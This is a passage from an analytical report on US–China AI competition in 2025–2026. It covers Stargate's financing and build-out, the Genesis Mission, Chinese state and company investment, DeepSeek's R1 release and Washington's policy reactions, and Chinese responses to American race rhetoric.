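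SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX were to supply Stargate's first equity, with SoftBank responsible for the finances. The federal government promised none of the money, but Trump promised executive orders to help the data centres get enough energy. Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, objected at once that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. In *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) took his remark as a sign of deserved scepticism about the headline figure.

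Part of the project was already under construction. Data Center Dynamics said the first site was probably Oracle's existing project in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres by satellite, reports in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that builders were clearing land there by the end of May 2024, almost eight months before the White House event.

The joint venture made little progress. In June 2025 Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, told investors that Stargate had not yet been formed. The Decoder relayed a report that OpenAI was counting Abilene as part of Stargate although SoftBank had no role there. Lenders were unwilling to finance data centres owned by a company that was losing money. DigiTimes reported in February 2026 that the venture still had no dedicated team. OpenAI turned to separate deals with Oracle and others. By the spring it was calling Stargate an "umbrella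 for our compute strategy", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, which drew on the Financial Times.

### What companies had built by November 2026

The table compares the main announcements with Epoch AI's estimates of what was running at Abilene, the most advanced site. IT power is the electrical capacity for computing equipment, excluding cooling.

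| Date | Announcement or decision | IT power running at Abilene | Estimated cost of that capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Partners announce Stargate | None | None |
| September 2025 | Five more sites, for a total of nearly 7 gigawatts (GW) and over $400 billion | 103 megawatts (MW) | $3.9 billion |
| March 2026 | Oracle and OpenAI drop plans to expand Abilene | 206 MW | $7.8 billion |
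| August 2026 | OpenAI leases a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy | 412 MW | $15.6 billion |
| November 2026 | Last two Abilene buildings probably begin operating | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

The completed site accounts for about 6% of the $500 billion, with nearly half of the four years gone. Total spending was higher because other sites were under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American sites that April, with more than 9 GW planned by 2029 and only Abilene in operation. Thomas (2026) reported in the Cleanview newsletter that by November construction was well under way in Shackelford County, Texas, where the state had just approved a very large gas power plant for the campus. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion. At that price the seven sites would cost roughly $370 billion, so the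 original goal was plausible, but much of the money had not yet been spent.

The partners' statements went further than their spending. In September 2025 SoftBank (2025) and its partners wrote of a "commitment we announced in January", although the January text had stated only an intention. Six months later the Abilene expansion fell through after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Microsoft then took on the neighbouring 900 MW site. An official in Beijing measuring American computing power would have had little reason to care which American company was the tenant.

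OpenAI's later deals spread the cost further. In the largest, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt data centre campus in Ohio from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of the data centres' value, but not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). By accepting such risks, private companies show that they expect heavy demand for AI, but their deals don't show what the American government intends.

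### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission was a government programme, which Trump created by executive order on 24 November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a research platform. In the order, published in the Federal Register, he referred to the steps his administration had taken "to win that race" and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A congressional commission had proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI a year earlier, but Genesis was for using AI in science. Its three areas were energy, basic discovery and national security, according to the American Institute of Physics.

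VentureBeat noted that the order came with no public cost estimate, no explicit appropriation and no account of who would pay for what. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted that federal agencies were cutting research grants heavily at the time. One of the department's first tasks, due within 90 days, was to identify computing resources that were already available. Congress had given the department $150 million that July for a very similar purpose, preparing the national laboratories' data for AI models. PYMNTS cited the view that Genesis resembled the department's work under President Biden.

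In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 agencies, including research awards, funding opportunities, data sets and facilities. An agency can attach the Genesis name to an award it would have made anyway, so the $5 billion is better read as an upper limit on new money than as an estimate of it. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's dollars.

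China had little need of Genesis as a model, since its science ministry had begun a programme on AI for science in March 2023. Six weeks after Trump's order, eight Chinese departments issued a plan for AI in manufacturing that aims for secure supplies of core AI technology by 2027, as Xinhua's *China aims for secure, reliable supply of AI core tech by 2027* (2026) reported. That goal addresses the chip controls much more directly than it does Genesis, a platform for scientists.

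### The Bank of China's trillion yuan

Within days of the Stargate announcement, Bank of China, one of the country's largest state-owned banks, said it would provide at least 1 trillion yuan over five years to companies throughout the AI industry. Of China's moves, this looked the most like an answer to Stargate. The bank was offering financing for computing centres, property insurance and help with raising money on capital markets. Borrowers have to repay loans, so the sum is not comparable to a budget. The pledge was still easy to present as part of a race, as ForkLog's *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race* did.

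In its 2024 annual report, Bank of China gave a domestic reason for the plan, presenting it as part of its "technology finance" and its support for "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's term for growth based on advanced technology. The bank's loans to "strategic emerging industries" grew by 26% in 2024 to 2.47 trillion yuan, an increase of about 510 billion. The AI pledge averages 200 billion a year, so the bank could meet it without lending to these industries any faster than before, although AI companies might get a much larger share.

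In May 2026 the bank pledged the same amount, at least 1 trillion yuan over five years, to biomedicine, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai* (2026). It had already produced a regional version of the AI plan, with 30 billion yuan for Guangxi, a southern region that hoped to sell AI services to South-East Asia, according to GMT8 Press' *The Bank of China announced the "Action Plan to Support the Development* (2025). The state bank seems to have been funding the government's favoured industries in turn. Stargate may have affected when the bank published the AI plan, but two days or so is too short to design one.

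### Funds, computing networks and companies

Other Chinese commitments have clearer origins. Investors registered a national AI industry fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), with money from the state chip fund, on 17 January 2025, four days before the Stargate announcement. In March 2025 the government's planning agency announced a venture capital fund meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. That came after Stargate, but the State Council had already issued measures to revive venture capital in June 2024.

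The closest Chinese counterpart to Stargate in scale is a national network of data centres. GMT8 Press, summarising a broker's note on news reports, puts the planned investment at about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network. The idea predates Stargate, since China approved eight computing hubs in 2022 under "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a policy to place data centres in regions with cheaper land and power. The new plan's reported purposes are to strengthen domestic AI and connect scattered facilities, though American spending may well have influenced its size.

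Private companies give the best evidence of a link between American announcements and Chinese investment. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years. At about the same time its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites his statement as a sign that the pursuit of AGI was spreading. That September Wu said he wanted to spend more, and forecast that the world would invest over $4 trillion in AI within five years. So Alibaba was paying attention to its competitors' spending, most of which was American. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before the Stargate event, and the model's success also gave Alibaba a reason to invest.

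### Comparing the sums

| Commitment | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | Over $800 billion (projected) | 2026 | Over $800 billion |
| Stargate | $500 billion | Four years | $125 billion |
| Chinese data centre network (reported) | $295 billion | Five years | $59 billion |
| Bank of China's AI pledge | $137.5 billion | Five years | $27.5 billion |
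| ByteDance's capital spending (reported in December 2025) | $23 billion | 2026 | $23 billion |
| Alibaba | $53 billion | Three years | $18 billion |
| Chinese venture capital fund | About $138 billion | 20 years | $7 billion |

The first row comes from Van Nieuwerburgh, who puts the same five companies' spending at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. They expected to spend more in 2026 than Stargate's partners had promised over four years. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of the Genesis commitments in under three days. A foreign ministry that watched only the Stargate and Genesis announcements would have missed most of the American build-out.

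The Chinese rows add up to about $135 billion a year, roughly a sixth of the American figure. The comparison is crude because the American companies also spend on warehouses and on data centres abroad, Bank of China may be lending to some of the same projects that appear in other rows, and the table leaves out Tencent, local governments and other Chinese banks. Land and construction are cheaper in China, but the savings are limited because computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus.

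In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the three largest sites in operation and the five largest planned ones are all in the United States. Epoch AI tracks American sites more thoroughly, although it includes smaller sites abroad to compensate.

China looks stronger when measured by the size of its AI industry. Caixin's *China Accelerates AI Push as Industry Surpasses 1.2 Trillion Yuan* (2026) reports the industry minister's figure of more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025. That is three times the 400 billion yuan target that the State Council's 2017 plan set for that year, if officials counted the same activities. Beijing's city government alone aims for a core AI industry of over 1 trillion yuan within two years, according to Xinhua's *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026).

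### What a symmetric reaction would have looked like

Chinese developers have mostly competed with cheaper models that anyone can download, and the government has encouraged people to use them. If China had responded to Stargate with a similar project, a ministry or leading company would probably have announced a few enormous campuses for training the most advanced models soon after January 2025, with a similar budget and officials citing the American project. The reported data centre network comes closest, but it is a public utility spread across the country.

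The main policy for doing so is "AI Plus", which Premier Li Qiang introduced in March 2024, ten months before Stargate. The State Council published the details in August 2025. The text reproduced by OODAloop calls for deep integration of AI with six areas, including industry, consumption and public services, by 2027, when more than 70% of the relevant users are supposed to have adopted AI devices and agents. Geopolitechs traces the approach to the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015, which moved everyday businesses such as restaurants online.

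Export controls prevented Chinese companies from legally importing enough of the best chips for a project the size of Stargate, so they had to economise whatever China's leaders wanted. Their economising therefore doesn't show that China saw the American build-out and decided not to compete. DigiChina's *Forum* on the five-year plan adopted in March 2026 notes that it was the first since the controls took effect. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H20 in 2025 is better evidence of what it wanted, and suggests that it cared more about independence than about adding capacity quickly.

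None of this rules out a secret response. Epoch AI argues that the massive cooling equipment a large AI site needs is hard to hide, and a secret Chinese Stargate would be difficult to build. But satellite images do not reveal who is using the computers or for what. Epoch AI also says it finds sites largely through company announcements, news reports and databases, and that it can miss smaller ones. A classified programme could occupy part of a commercial campus or several modest buildings. Its budget would be just as hard to find, since the United States publishes only overall totals for intelligence spending and China gives few details of its military budget. Each government's intelligence agencies may know more about the other's programmes, so some of their decisions may rest on evidence that outside researchers cannot see.

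## DeepSeek and the American policy response in 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory in Hangzhou with close ties to the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its best AI model, R1, for anyone to download, test and build on. Outside researchers could therefore study it directly, which they cannot do with a classified programme. American investors, agencies and legislators began reacting within days. This time the evidence of capability came from China, so the episode can help show whether the American government treats such evidence differently from Chinese speeches and plans.

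### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in late December 2024. R1, which works through problems step by step before answering, followed on 20 January 2025. Both have 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but use only 37 billion of them to process each word or part of a word. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, R1 reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1.

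The models became famous for a training cost of under $6 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculated a cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this covered only V3's official training, not earlier research and experiments. Many news reports wrongly applied the figure to R1. The figure is also a poor guide to the company's size. A later report by the House Select Committee on China cites an outside estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, of which the 2,048 used for V3 would be about 3%.

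Outsiders could check part of the claim. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the computing it needs, and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The low cost was therefore believable and consistent with the known economics of training.

A Chinese minister's claim to be close to the American frontier would have been easy to make and hard to verify, whereas any American laboratory could download R1 and test it within hours. DeepSeek also had commercial reasons to release the model, so there was less reason to suspect that Beijing had staged the release as a message. But laboratories could not tell from the model how many chips DeepSeek owned, where the chips came from, or whether DeepSeek had used American models to train it. Much of the argument in Washington was about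 these questions.

### A wake-up call

V3 and its cost figure had been public for a month before investors panicked. On 27 January, as DeepSeek's app was becoming the most downloaded in the United States, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%, according to *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025). The wider American market lost over $1 trillion. R1 was new evidence, but it was already a week old, so the app's sudden popularity probably affected the timing of the panic more than anything in the technical report did.

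That day President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (2025) reports that he also saw a cheaper way of building AI as "a positive" and hoped American companies would find the same solution instead of "spending billions and billions". Meyer's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (2025) reports that David Sacks, his adviser on AI, said R1 showed that "the AI race will be very competitive". Sacks added that it proved Trump right to have repealed President Biden's AI safety rules. Trump had repealed them on the day DeepSeek released R1.

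In the self-fulfilling argument, a rival's preparations follow race rhetoric. Here, a rival's product prompted a burst of race rhetoric, although both men had talked about AI in these terms before.

### Which measures were about DeepSeek?

The table lists the main American measures. For each, it shows whether officials or legislators cited DeepSeek as a reason and whether the measure was already in preparation.

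| Measure | Date | Did they name DeepSeek? | Already in preparation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on government devices | From 24 January 2025 | Yes, mostly over data security | No |
| Bill to ban DeepSeek on federal devices | 7 February | Yes | No |
| Bill to control technology transfers to China | 7 February | Yes | Yes, the sponsor had introduced the same text in 2023 |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | 9 April | Legislators did, the official reason did not | Yes, under discussion since 2024 |
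| Withdrawal of the AI diffusion rule | Mid-May | No | Industry had opposed the rule since January |
| Federal support for open models | July | Only some legislators did | Partly, earlier policy already favoured open-source AI |
| Ban on DeepSeek in Pentagon and intelligence systems | December | Yes, in the text of the law | No |

The measures most clearly about DeepSeek cost the government very little. Of all the measures, the H20 requirement cost American business the most, and it was also one of the oldest ideas.

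The Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek on 24 January, three days before the market fell. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) gives the dates of the restrictions that followed. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking the service on 28 January, after employees had used it for about two days. The House of Representatives, NASA and Texas had banned it by the end of the month, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Parts of the Commerce Department had also banned it by March.

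DeepSeek caused these bans, but its technical achievement was not the main reason. Officials worried mostly about sensitive data reaching servers in China, malicious software and censorship. A mediocre Chinese chatbot with as many American users would have raised the same worries, and the Texas order covered other Chinese AI apps too. The bans are evidence that Washington noticed a popular Chinese product, but they don't establish that it had revised its view of Chinese AI.

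Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to remove DeepSeek from federal devices. Gottheimer called the company "a five-alarm national security fire". On the same day, Representative Mark Green reintroduced his 2023 bill on technology transfers word for word and presented it as a response to DeepSeek. Senator Josh Hawley had already proposed, on 29 January, a sweeping separation of American and Chinese AI.

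The ban that became law was narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that the annual defence act bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, High-Flyer or any company from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with waivers for research and some security work. The act also requires the director of national intelligence to have DeepSeek removed from intelligence agencies' systems.

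By 31 January, US officials were also investigating whether DeepSeek had bought banned chips through Singapore, according to Fortune (2025). Singapore later charged three people over illegal exports. The US investigation was a policy response to the model itself, because officials would not have asked where a weak model's chips came from.

The House committee's report, published on 16 April, found that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The committee also judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Much of the published evidence came from OpenAI, a competitor, although American security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies in September 2026. The committee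 called DeepSeek's emergence a warning that China could innovate quickly despite American efforts to stop it. It recommended a licence requirement for the H20, which the government had already imposed, and controls on remote access to American chips, which the government did not adopt until November 2026.

### The H20 restriction

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the chip rule that BIS tightened in October 2023, and by early 2025 it was the most powerful AI chip the company could legally sell to China. It was relatively slow at training models but good at inference, which means running models that are already trained.

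The idea of restricting the H20 predated R1. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told Reuters in January 2025 that high-level officials had been discussing it for more than half a year. "DeepSeek highlights it," he added in the version that Arab News carried. On 29 January, the leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025) asked the national security adviser to consider controlling the H20, saying that DeepSeek's latest model had made "extensive use" of it. DeepSeek's account of V3 lists only H800s as the training chips, so the legislators may have been referring to chips used to run the model, or may have confused the H20 with the H800.

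By early April the controls on Nvidia's H20 chip were ready. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, reported on 9 April that the White House had put them on hold. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's club, and the company had promised to invest in American data centres. But Nvidia later disclosed that the government had told it that same day that H20 exports to China would need a licence. Five days later officials said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported that Nvidia expected charges of $5.5 billion for unsold chips and related commitments.

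The official reason was that Chinese buyers might use H20s in supercomputers, which American rules had restricted since 2022. The Commerce Department did not mention DeepSeek, but the official reason still had some connection to the company. The Institute for Progress argued on 15 April that the machine DeepSeek had used to train V3 probably broke the supercomputer rule.

DeepSeek also made the H20 chip more valuable to China. Chinese companies wanted the chip to run DeepSeek's models and ordered $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025, partly to stockpile before a ban. Leaving the H20 unrestricted therefore benefited China more in April than it had the previous autumn, regardless of what American officials had concluded about Chinese ability.

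The trade war was also escalating. Days earlier, China had responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring licences for rare-earth exports. In June the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional hearing that the department imposed controls for reasons of national security and foreign policy. But when the administration reversed the H20 restriction in July, the treasury secretary called it "a negotiating chip", according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China Democrats (2025). Most likely, DeepSeek made an existing proposal a higher priority and the trade war helped decide when it took effect.

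### The diffusion rule and open models

The Trump administration withdrew the AI diffusion rule in May 2025, which suggests that DeepSeek did not simply push Washington towards tighter controls. *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push* (Hawkins and Leonard, 2025) reported on 9 January, before R1 came out, that the Biden administration was preparing this worldwide licensing system. In February Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Kessler to strengthen the rule "in light of DeepSeek". The Trump administration said it withdrew the rule because it would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. Nvidia and other technology companies had lobbied against the rule from the start.

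Support for open models, which anyone can download and modify, owed more to DeepSeek. But both countries had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls escalated, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration argued that open models had strategic value because they could become global standards. That month John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, cited R1 when he warned that China was giving models away as "a deliberate strategy to capture market share".

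Companies also acted. At the end of January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August the company released two models that anyone could download. Both look like responses to competition from DeepSeek, and a Chinese speech probably would not have produced them.

### Opposite lessons about export controls

Critics of the chip controls thought R1 proved their point. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that V3 and R1 showed Chinese companies could build advanced models despite the controls. It also argues that the controls disrupted the chip industry and blocked cooperation on AI safety. Some critics went further and said that the scarcity of chips had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

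Supporters of the controls drew the opposite conclusion from the same models. Warren and Hawley (2025) called DeepSeek "an export control failure" but blamed loopholes and lobbying. The first chip rule did not cover the H800, and by their account the industry delayed a correction for over a year while Chinese companies stockpiled chips. The House committee's leaders pointed out that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had described the American embargo on high-end chips as a major obstacle. Sam Bresnick of CSET told Fortune that the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to have their full effect.

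The supporters had the better case about timing. DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally before the October 2023 update, so V3 was largely a test of the first rule and provided little evidence about the update. This also weakens the suggestion that DeepSeek must have cheated, at least for the chips it reported using for V3.

DeepSeek's models were poor evidence on whether the chip controls were working, because nobody can observe how good R1 would have been if DeepSeek had been able to buy any chips it wanted. A strong model trained on few chips could mean that the controls were hurting and DeepSeek had economised, or that advanced chips mattered less than Washington believed. Both explanations predict the evidence about equally well, so it gave observers little reason to change their minds, and most participants in the debate kept their original views.

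Jin and colleagues counted how often programmers copied public language-model projects to work on them, and compared activity around major American policy events. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project for Chinese projects and by 0.012 for American ones, and the two diverged most around export controls. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power. This fits the critics' view that the controls redirected Chinese effort. But copying a project is free, the finding is a correlation, and it cannot show whether Chinese AI became stronger or weaker than it would have been without the controls.

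The argument continued into January 2026, when the House Select Committee on China (2026) reported in a letter that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train V3 efficiently. Critics of the export controls often cite the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3, but Moolenaar quoted the figure as a reason to enforce strict conditions on sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200.

### How far behind was China?

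The House committee's report opens by quoting an unnamed American AI executive, who said that the supposed 18-month American lead was "closer to three months". Release dates allow a rough check. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version that December, so if R1 matched o1 in January, DeepSeek was between six weeks and four months behind. But OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, which the public could not yet use. Comparing only released products leaves out such models, so it tends to understate the leader's advantage. And if DeepSeek learned partly from OpenAI's outputs, R1 showed that it could follow quickly but not that it could lead.

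In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model won on almost all of them, and solved over 20% more of the tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model also matched DeepSeek's best at about a third less cost, so Chinese AI was not always the cheaper option. The centre was not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as proof of American dominance. Still, the results are consistent with what Jack Clark of Anthropic, which also has a stake in the debate because it favours strict controls, had said in May: that people had exaggerated DeepSeek's abilities and that it would be a closer competitor with more chips.

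Comparisons in 2026 still put the best downloadable Chinese models some months behind the best American products. Officials who feared in January 2025 that China had caught up were therefore wrong, as were those who had assumed an American lead of a year or two. R1 was good evidence against a lead that long, but much weaker evidence that China had caught up.

### China's declarations in the same year

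The Chinese government also published its ambitions for AI in 2025. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in July, promoted cross-border open-source cooperation, and the details of its "AI Plus" initiative, released in August, called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. American officials and analysts read these documents, but no American ban or licence requirement is known to have been a response to either. The defence act of December 2025 names DeepSeek. Moolenaar's letter of January 2026 discusses DeepSeek's chips, its efficiency and the Chinese military's use of its models.

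The letter does rely on one Chinese policy, Military-Civil Fusion, under which civilian companies are supposed to support the armed forces. Moolenaar used it to argue that no Chinese customer could be relied on to be civilian. American officials had used China's 2017 AI plan in much the same way, to judge what Chinese capabilities were for.

This comparison suggests that the United States reacted more to evidence of Chinese capability than to Chinese declarations, but the declarations of 2025 were a weak test. They were about cooperation and using AI in factories and public services, and did not threaten to overtake the United States. DeepSeek also had millions of American users, so it was more visible in the United States than any State Council document.

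### Did Washington do much more than talk?

A sceptic could say that DeepSeek produced mostly speeches, letters and bills, and that domestic interests explain the rest. Device bans are inexpensive. DeepSeek gave Green a new justification for an old bill, and gave Sacks one for a repeal that had already happened. American AI companies could use a Chinese rival to argue for government support. The pause before the H20 restriction shows Nvidia's influence, and Huang met Trump again shortly before the reversal in July.

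Much of this is right, and Soviet weapons designers similarly used SDI to promote projects they already had. But domestic interests conflicted. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, while Warren, Hawley and the House committee wanted it to sell fewer, so lobbying alone cannot explain why the H20 restriction went ahead after the White House had reportedly shelved it.

In 2025 an interagency committee privately approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts exports of American goods and technology to the firms on it. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* first revealed the decision in June 2026. The decision is the best evidence that officials took DeepSeek seriously, because a private vote gains nothing with voters or investors and so was probably not for show. As of that report, the administration had still not published the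 listing because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

According to CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), the government added companies to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and late June 2026. DeepSeek was waiting to be added along with more than 100 other companies, including the memory maker CXMT, which Warren and Hawley had wanted on the list since February 2025.

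## Essays, slogans and official AI race statements, 2024–2026

DeepSeek released R1 after more than half a year of public American calls to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive work. More such statements followed, and in September 2026 President Trump renamed the field "Super Intelligence". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that China may not be racing now but could feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. If that has already begun, it should show in Chinese reactions to these statements, and especially in the policies that followed.

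| Statement | Date | Authority behind it | Most official Chinese reaction known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | None, a private essay | None, though private commentators discussed it |
| Congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI | November 2024 | Advice to Congress | None to this proposal |
| *Winning the Race*, the American AI Action Plan | July 2025 | White House policy, without new money | Indirect criticism by China's premier |
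| Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* | 12 September 2026 | None, a company executive's essay | Criticism by the foreign ministry |
| Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" | 13 September 2026 | The president's, but the remark ordered nothing | None separate from the reaction to Amodei |
| "Super Intelligence" as the official name for AI | September 2026 | The president's, followed by an executive order | The foreign ministry "respects" the choice |

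Beijing did not reserve its sharpest words for the most powerful speakers. It criticised a company executive more openly than it did the president.

### Two calls for a national effort

Aschenbrenner published his essay two months after OpenAI fired him as a researcher. He argued that AGI was plausible by 2027, and that it could then automate AI research and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He believed that whoever had superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the United States to guard its laboratories' secrets and stay well ahead of China. He expected the government to eventually run the effort. He also started an investment fund based on his forecasts.

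Aschenbrenner presented the race partly as a way to make AI safe. He wrote that a healthy lead "gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use some of that time to make AI systems follow human intentions. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would not attack before the United States won the race, and that an American government would choose to use its lead for safety work.

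There is no known Chinese government response to the essay. Sina Finance's *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026), a private commentator's column on existential risk, summarised it more than two years later. The columnist mentioned the essay's description of countries mobilising power, chips and energy for a technological contest, but used the essay mainly to explain how AI might improve itself. The columnist concluded that infrastructure had grown roughly as forecast while safety lagged badly. Critics regard the essay as a call to race, but this columnist found a safety warning in it.

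The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had more standing. Congress created it in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, though it can only recommend laws. In November 2024, its top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also recommended long-term government contracts for AI companies and the highest defence priority for the supplies they needed. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report contained no real evidence that China was racing to AGI.

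China's foreign ministry usually dismisses the commission's reports as biased, and it does not seem to have replied separately to this proposal. Beijing had good reason to wait, since Congress ignores many of the commission's recommendations.

### Two plans in one week

The White House published *Winning the Race* on 23 July 2025. It described the United States as in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's AI standards and gain economic and military benefits. It sought dominance in the AI industry generally more than in AGI. The document recommended more than 90 federal actions, mostly on deregulation, data centres, adoption and exports. Some were aimed at China, including closing gaps in the export controls on chipmaking equipment and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. These recommendations made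 it better evidence of American policy than either of the earlier texts, though agencies still had to carry them out.

Three days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang warned, without naming the United States, that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China also released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which covered shared infrastructure, open-source software, common standards, safety and help for poorer countries.

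China could not have drafted its plan in the three days after the American one was released, although news coverage set the two side by side. The conference takes place every summer, and the Chinese plan developed a governance initiative that Xi Jinping had announced in October 2023. The American plan may have made the contrast more attractive to Beijing, and Li could have adjusted his speech to sharpen it.

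China followed up after the conference. Wang and Jiang, of Fudan University's research centre on AI governance, describe a shift since then from principles to institutions, training and projects. The new organisation was established in Shanghai in 2026. This could also be seen as competition, since a country that leads an international body gains influence over the rules, but the contest is for the support of developing countries, and China could win it without building AGI first.

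### Amodei's essay

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote mainly to argue for slowing AI down. He predicted that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet unless researchers agreed to slow their work. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger" to the United States and the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. But he thought slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

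State media reacted within a day. The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper under the Communist Party, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes the newspaper's view that the essay's real agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development". It also reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed the essay, which made it look less like one company's opinion. Beijing Daily accused America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script in the headline of *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). A Chinese expert called the rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless" in a Global Times report that People's Daily Online republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

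The foreign ministry was milder. On 14 September its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told a journalist who asked about the essay that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that everyone should work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Stan reported that the commerce ministry also commented on the essay. In a separate dispute, the ministry had just accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry", after American agencies charged Chinese developers with copying American models.

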